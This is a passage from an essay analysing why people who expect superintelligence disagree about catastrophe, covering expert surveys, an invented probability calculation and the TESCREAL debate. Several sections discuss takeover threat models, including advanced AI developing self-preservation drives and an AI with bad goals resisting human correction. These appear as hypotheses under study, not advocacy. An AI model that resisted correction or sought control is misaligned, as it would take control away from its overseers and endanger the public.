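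- **AI as a controllable tool.** Future AIs will have no goals of their own, we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and people overstate the catastrophic risks.
- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

The split between Field's two clusters looks like a dispute over instrumental convergence, but neither cluster fits the optimists very well. Goertzel's and Kurzweil's optimism doesn't depend on AI remaining a tool, so the clusters may explain why forecast sceptics differ from pessimists better than they explain why Kurzweil differs from Yudkowsky.

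Field's other results suggest that many of the unworried respondents doubted the forecast. Overall, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% agreed that existing methods of machine learning can produce it. On a scale from 1 to 5, academics' average agreement that AGI is too far away was 3.18, while safety researchers' was 1.86.

Field suggests that some experts are unworried because they don't know the arguments. Nearly two-thirds of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also be reversed, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

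Two experiments count against ignorance as the main explanation of the disagreement. Field had respondents read one of four short passages, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article, and the respondents' opinions hardly changed. The risk sceptics in the 2023 debate spent far longer learning about the pessimists' case, and their opinions hardly changed either.

The sample has weaknesses. Only about one in eleven respondents was a safety researcher, and most of them came from the fellowship that supported the study. About nine in ten of the people Field emailed didn't answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

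### Newer panels

Larger panels have since asked similar questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a group of 339 experts who make regular forecasts. Disagreement among the experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest.

In the spring 2026 survey that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes, 57.5% of the experts on this panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, expected it in 2050, four years after that 20-year period ends. Many of these experts were therefore optimistic about a period in which they didn't expect AGI to exist.

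The next survey came closer to separating the forecast from the danger. The institute asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and described two possible worlds. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

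| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These experts think a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if AI progress is rapid, so the forecast of progress matters a great deal. But if they were calm only because they doubted that forecast, we would expect them to become pessimists when they assume rapid progress. Most of them don't, so they must also doubt something else in the pessimists' argument.

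Judging by their written explanations, worried and unworried forecasters agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. This is a version of the dispute about usable warnings. However, it is hard to imagine a world you don't expect, and some experts may have unknowingly kept their usual calm when judging the rapid scenario.

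*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants see the group's answers and can revise their own. Their typical estimates of harm were similar, but they differed sharply over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. The study proposes settling such disputes through adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what would change their minds. The 22 participants tried this in 2023, and they changed their views so little that it is hard to be very hopeful about it.

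### Which findings apply to people who share the forecast

We can sort the main findings by asking whether each disagreement would remain if everybody accepted that superintelligence is near, self-improving and powerful:

| Finding | Would the disagreement remain? |
|---|---|
| Ten optimistic arguments on the podcast rely on there being no near-term path to superintelligence | No |
| The 2023 groups gave 2045 and 2450 as the date when AI displaces humans | No |
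| Field's respondents disagree about whether AGI is too far away to worry about | No |
| Risk sceptics think killing everyone would stay difficult | Mostly not, because this doubts the AI's power |
| Field's respondents disagree about whether AI will be a tool or an agent | Partly, though Goertzel and Kurzweil don't rely on its being a tool |
| The 2023 groups disagree about how often AI will develop dangerous goals | Yes |
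| LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether people can correct failures in time | Yes |
| Experts who imagine rapid progress disagree about whether warnings will lead to action | Yes |

The remaining disagreements are about goals and correction. Merging with AI hardly comes up, perhaps because few people outside Kurzweil's circle rely on it. Nobody in these studies directly asked whether slightly wrong values would be disastrous, so their results don't show how many people disagree about that premise.

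### A worked comparison

Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and we multiply their probabilities. The numbers below are invented. "Bad goals" means goals far enough from ours to cause a disaster, which covers both the link between intelligence and goals and the fragility of values.

| Premise | Pessimist | Optimist | Forecast sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives soon, through AI improving itself | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
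| It is powerful enough to overpower humanity | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| It has bad goals | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| People fail to correct it in time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Merging with AI doesn't protect people | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| **Chance of catastrophe** | **49%** | **0.7%** | **0.7%** |

The optimist and the forecast sceptic give the same answer but disagree about every premise. The optimist already accepts the forecast, but if the sceptic adopted the other two people's numbers for it, the sceptic's answer would rise from 0.7% to 49%.

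The pessimist's answer is about 68 times the optimist's. We can see where this comes from by letting them swap one premise at a time:

| Premise they swap | The pessimist's 49% becomes | The optimist's 0.7% becomes | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad goals | 5.5% | 6.5% | 9 |
| Failed correction | 12% | 2.9% | 4 |
| No protection from merging | 26% | 1.4% | 1.9 |

With these numbers, goals matter most and merging matters least. Swapping any one of the three makes the pessimist much less worried, but the optimist still expects things to go well. The optimist's figure rises to 26% only if we swap both goals and correction.

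### Why the multiplication misleads

The calculation treats the premises as independent, as if an AI's goals had no bearing on whether people could correct it. But an AI with bad goals would have a reason to resist correction, while one with good goals might help. The optimist should therefore ask how likely correction is to fail *if the goals are bad*.

Suppose the optimist thinks correction would fail 80% of the time with bad goals and about 13% of the time with good ones. Since the chance of bad goals is 0.1, the overall chance that correction fails is still 0.2, as in the table, but the chance of catastrophe rises from 0.7% to 2.9%. If merging would also fail to protect people in 95% of the cases where everything else had gone wrong, the chance of catastrophe would be 5.5%, nearly eight times the original figure. The overall chance that merging doesn't help could still be 0.5, so the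 optimist would give the same answers as before to a survey that asked about each premise separately.

The pessimist's answer is much less sensitive to dependence between the premises. If we keep the 0.72 for the shared forecast and let the other three premises depend on each other in any way that fits the table, the pessimist's chance of catastrophe is between 47% and 58%, and the optimist's is between 0 and 7.2%. Optimists who rely on several safeguards therefore need to say whether the safeguards would fail together.

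Changing one premise while holding the others fixed helps us see what an argument depends on, but when people change their minds, they may revise several premises at once. Someone who came to believe that AI progress was much faster than they had thought would probably lower their estimate of our chances of correcting mistakes and of merging in time.

Which outcome we break into steps also matters. Teshi, a participant in the 2023 debate, noticed that risk sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that must go right for it to survive. If there are five steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is 33%, which makes whichever outcome they lead to look unlikely. Neither list is wrong in itself, but people can easily leave out other routes to the same outcome. The table above lists things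 that must go wrong, and it leaves out human misuse of AI and a slow loss of control without any takeover.

Even a careful calculation may make people sound more certain than they are. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a single number would hide that uncertainty. Likewise, an optimist who can't tell whether the chance of bad goals is 0.1 or 0.5 should give a range of 0.7% to 3.6%, even before allowing for safeguards that fail together.

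## Whether the two groups hold one creed

In the worked comparison, an optimist and a pessimist who accepted the same forecast gave probabilities of catastrophe that differed by a factor of almost 70. Some critics think the similarities between such people matter more than this difference. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres group their ideologies under the name TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are overlapping hopes that technology will let people overcome their biological limits and settle space. Rationalism is a community devoted to better reasoning, effective altruism is a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, and longtermism is the view that the far future deserves a great deal of moral weight.

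### The case for one creed

Torres set out the case in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. It goes roughly like this:

1. The seven ideologies grew out of one another from the late 1980s on, beginning with the Extropians, the first organised group of modern transhumanists.
2. The same people shaped several of them, and the communities around them have always overlapped.
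3. They share a picture of the best future, in which people become immortal, redesign themselves and fill the universe with trillions of descendants.
4. Superintelligence is the most direct way to reach that future, and a badly made one would destroy it, so nearly everything depends on superintelligence.
5. Optimists and pessimists therefore belong to one movement and disagree about how its central project will turn out.

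Torres's favourite example of the overlap is Bostrom, who took part in the Extropian movement, anticipates the singularity and helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres was a transhumanist and a longtermist before becoming what they call an "ardent apostate".

In 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's house, and the two camps blamed each other. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres describes this as a family dispute, which can be vicious even though the relatives "share most everything else".

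In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with Gebru, Torres said that the two schools have the same vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. That is a large difference, because if Yudkowsky came to share Kurzweil's estimate, he would have no reason to want a ban.

But Gebru and Torres have another purpose in grouping them. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, traces the drive to build AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. (Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of the British Eugenics Society.) Gebru and Torres think the AGI movement still has many of the old prejudices, and that it uses talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid answering for the harm AI does to marginalised people now. *Whose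 Safety?* (2026) adds that the humanity this movement hopes to liberate doesn't really include Black people. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky may well look alike to someone whose main concern is a biased hiring program, since neither spends his time on that problem.

### Ruin and paradise in one story

Scholars of religion noticed a resemblance long before anyone coined the acronym. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular books about robots and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Both groups of writers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to live there in purified bodies. In Kurzweil's and Moravec's versions, a mind escapes its slow, mortal body by becoming software.

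Geraci's main examples were optimists, but other writers have since included the pessimists. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same sequence in religious prophecy and in talk of superintelligence: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and utopia. In the AI version, the rescuers are the researchers who solve alignment. Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, similarly thinks fear of AI disguises faith in technology, because prophets of destruction also promise salvation.

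Yudkowsky hopes for something like paradise if people solve alignment, so the comparison has some basis. But Thelot's claim that the cataclysm is *necessary* for paradise in both stories gets the pessimists wrong. In the Book of Revelation, a new heaven and new earth follow the disaster, whereas in Yudkowsky's forecast nothing good ever follows it. He sees ruin and paradise as alternative outcomes, and he wants humanity to stop before reaching the point that decides between them.

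Goertzel's forecast fits the religious sequence better than any pessimist's does, because he expects terrorism and crackdowns in the years before a benevolent superintelligence. Kurzweil predicts smooth progress, which leaves much less room for a time of suffering.

People inside the family use the religious comparison too. After the attack on Altman's house, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance quickly, accused the pessimists of preaching for an "apocalypse cult". Bostrom, by contrast, argues that transhumanism can't be a religious movement because so many transhumanists have scientific or philosophical expertise, according to *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*. This defence is weak, since plenty of scientists are religious. A better one would be that outsiders can check transhumanists' arguments, at least where the evidence exists.

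### The case against

Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist community, accepts part of Torres's account. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* compares it to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would be struck by how much Republicans and Democrats agree on: citizens should elect their leaders, people may criticise those in charge, and the same laws should apply to everyone. "Liberal democracy" is a useful name for these assumptions. Likewise, Brennan thinks an outsider who overhears Yudkowsky and Andreessen will understand them better after learning what both take for granted.

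Brennan objects that Torres rarely distinguishes the premises behind a debate from the beliefs of the people in it. An effective altruist may decide that AI is dangerous without wanting to become posthuman or settle other planets. Many people have recently joined the argument about superintelligence without having heard of extropianism.

Torres's definitions make this distinction easy to miss. In the first Truthdig essay, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later as anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. Under the second definition, two people could qualify without sharing an ideology. One might be a rationalist who gives to malaria charities through effective altruism, and the other a cosmist from the old Extropian mailing list.

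Globaia, which adapted Gebru and Torres's paper for a general audience, describes a more careful version of their claim that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI. In this version, not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views, and many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. Brennan's objection doesn't refute this version, because a movement can shape an industry without all its members agreeing. But this version is about why companies are building AGI, and it could be true whether or not Kurzweil and Yudkowsky hold the same creed.

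Even as a claim about causes, it has critics. *Against TESCREALISM* points out that Democratic politics are also influential among people who work on AI, and asks whether they belong in the bundle too. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the label is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. He has a point about the history, since Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, more than twenty years before the Extropians organised. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging, and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement this powerful and dangerous.

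Other critics object to the politics that the label implies. James Hughes, who directs IEET, and the researcher Eli Sennesh wrote the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". As its title suggests, they think the theory has something in common with a conspiracy theory, and they defend a left-wing futurism against it. They also discussed the subject on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

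Hughes's politics are a counterexample to the idea that all transhumanists are libertarians. IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism* reprints a 2014 declaration that supports many of Kurzweil's hopes, including publicly funded research to slow ageing. The declaration also calls for rights for all persons, "human or not", and for a guaranteed income and healthcare for everybody. The newer agenda adds calls for higher taxes on the rich and for experiments with public ownership of the most powerful AI models.

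Torres could answer with an episode Hughes recalls in *Left Transhumanism*. When money from the investor Peter Thiel began to reach the World Transhumanist Association, members started talking about seasteading, or founding new societies at sea. Hughes wanted longevity treatments for everyone, "not just people who fly to an offshore island". This suggests that a rich donor could change the conversation, as Torres would expect, but also that people who share a hope for longer lives can disagree bitterly about who should get them.

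Torres and Brennan disagree about whether pessimists want humanity to survive, partly because they disagree about personal identity. Torres says that even the best outcome of the AGI race would eliminate our species. Brennan answers that Yudkowsky is one of the most "anti-death people" they have ever met. These statements can both be true, because Torres counts a world of uploaded minds as human extinction, while Brennan would count an upload with Brennan's memories and personality as Brennan.

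### Four ways to compare them

Much of this disagreement comes from people using different standards for what makes a creed. Two groups might share factual beliefs, values, a history or advice about what to do, and optimists and pessimists share some of these but not others.

Both groups accept the forecast, which most people would find astonishing. Their disagreements about goals, correction and merging are also mostly factual, even if nobody can settle them yet.

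How much the groups agree also depends on who represents the optimists. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan says that Andreessen and Yudkowsky both assume the future will get very strange very quickly. Brennan later told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to be transformative only in the way the internet was. The two descriptions seem incompatible. If the second is right, Andreessen is closer to a forecast sceptic, and we can learn little from his quarrel with Yudkowsky about people who share a forecast. Kurzweil and Goertzel are better examples, and Torres's case looks stronger when they represent the optimists.

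The two groups' values are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Muehlhauser and Goertzel agreed in 2012 that involuntary death is bad, and Yudkowsky and Kurzweil would both like people to live as long as they want.

The sharpest differences in values are between people who want humans, or something that shares our values, to inherit the future and people who don't mind being replaced. An early website of the effective accelerationists, or e/acc, who want AI to develop fast and without regulation, declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Neither Goertzel nor Yudkowsky would sign that, so on this question an optimist and a pessimist can be closer to each other than to the accelerationists. (*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) likewise treats accelerationism as overlapping with these communities but having features of its own.)

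Torres's argument is best supported by the groups' history and membership. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the Singularity Summit in 2006, and Goertzel worked at Yudkowsky's institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 asked AI companies to pause training their strongest systems for at least six months. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't careful enough about safety, and raised money from people connected to effective altruism.

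But their shared history doesn't necessarily mean the two groups share a creed today. At the end of 2012, Yudkowsky's institute, on the pessimist side, sold its "Singularity" name and the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, which the optimist Kurzweil had co-founded. The institute soon became MIRI. The two groups still share some neighbourhoods and friends, and Brennan describes going to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

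The two groups give opposite advice. Soares and Connor Leahy, another pessimist, argue for a global halt to the AI race in *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode that traces their movement back to the Extropians. Goertzel would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could. Companies are also openly pursuing superintelligence. In 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence, and the next year Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs.

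Torres replies that the two sides differ only about timing. Accelerationists think society is ready for superintelligence, many effective altruists think it isn't yet, and both want to colonise space eventually. This is partly true, since even Yudkowsky and Soares may favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. But a disagreement about timing can still be important. Two doctors might agree that a patient needs an operation, yet give very different advice if one wants to operate this afternoon and the other wants to wait until doctors understand basic anatomy.

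People with very different beliefs also sometimes give the same advice. Torres, as Brennan points out, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Grouping people by their advice would therefore put Torres in the same creed as Yudkowsky. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. Its signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

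### Whether the forecast predicts the rest

In his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse suggested a way to tell a belief system from a set of unrelated opinions. He said that "constraint" binds a belief system together, and that we can measure it by how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. For example, Converse thought that if an American opposed expanding Social Security, we could guess that they also opposed steeply progressive taxes. He found much more constraint among candidates for Congress than among ordinary voters.

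We can be fairly sure that anyone who accepts the shared forecast thinks AI is one of the most important things happening in the world. People who have been in these circles for long may also want to live for centuries, and have probably thought about having their brains frozen. But we can't tell from their acceptance of the forecast alone whether they expect paradise or extinction, or whether they want to fund AI laboratories or close them.

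Nobody has run Converse's test on people who accept the whole forecast. The closest evidence comes from the 2023 debate, where the risk sceptics and the concerned participants had similar expectations of what AI would be able to do by 2100 but very different forecasts of catastrophe. This doesn't settle whether the two groups hold one creed, because they also disagreed about how much AI would change the world. It does show that believing in very capable machines is, by itself, a poor guide to how much danger someone sees.

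Converse also argued that in a tightly bound belief system, a person who gives up one belief has to adjust others. When Yudkowsky changed sides, he reversed both his view of a superintelligence's goals and his advice about building one, but he kept his forecast of when it would arrive. His advice was therefore bound much more tightly to his view of its goals than to his forecast. If he had given up the forecast instead, he would have lost most of his reason for either hope or fear.

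Converse allowed that ideas can also go together for social reasons, because a small group of thinkers combines them and other people adopt the whole package. This is close to what Torres says about the Extropians. It would explain why someone who learned about superintelligence from Extropians might also become interested in cryonics, although neither idea implies the other. The package doesn't include a view on whether AI will kill us.

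The two groups might look more alike if we add a vertical axis to the usual left-right map of politics. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* discusses such an axis, with people who want technology to lift us past our natural limits at the top and people who want us to live within those limits at the bottom. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky are both near the top if we place them by their hopes, but what Yudkowsky wants governments to do this year would place him with many people from the bottom.

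By Converse's standard, optimists and pessimists share part of a belief system, but that part doesn't determine what they expect or recommend. Brennan's comparison with liberal democracy seems about right. Torres can still say that they belong to one tradition, just as Lutherans and Catholics are both Christians. Knowing this is of some use to a historian, but it would hardly help a government decide whether to permit a larger training run.

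### Whether origins say anything about truth

The resemblance between warnings about AI and older prophecies doesn't justify taking the warnings less seriously. Thelot concludes from it that they are of less concern for policy and more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But a prediction can resemble prophecy and still come true. In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities and the survivors build a peaceful world state. The plot resembles Revelation, with its ruin, rescue and paradise. Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next year. Atomic bombs were later built, but no world state has formed. Readers couldn't have used the resemblance to Revelation to tell which prediction would come true.

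Thelot makes a better argument by citing a Wikipedia list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. The list shows that people often feel certain about an approaching apocalypse when none is coming, so a pessimist's certainty shouldn't persuade us much. But most of those predictions came from scripture or revelation, so they are a poor guide to a prediction based on how machines behave in experiments. Such a list could also exist only if every past prediction of human extinction had failed, because otherwise nobody would be left to compile it.

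If resembling a religion discredited a belief, it would discredit Kurzweil's prediction of immortality at least as much as Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction, so the resemblance can't help anyone choose between the optimists and the pessimists. The link with eugenics can't either. Gebru and Torres may be right that ugly attitudes have survived in these movements, and that would be a good reason to keep the people who hold those attitudes away from power, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would resist correction.

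When we rely on people's judgement instead of their evidence, it matters where they got their views. Suppose a sensible person is three times as likely to accept the shared forecast if it is true as if it is false. If two people reach it separately, their agreement multiplies the odds in its favour by nine. If one simply learned it from the other, their agreement multiplies the odds only by three, however fiercely they have argued since. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both took part in the Extropian movement, and Shane Legg of DeepMind once worked for Goertzel, so their agreement about the forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. Measurements of what AI can do don't have this weakness, because a model's score doesn't depend on which community its makers belonged to.

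This discount applies only to what the two groups agree on. People from the same mailing lists, conferences and offices took opposite sides on the disputed premises, so their shared history can't explain either side's view of those premises.
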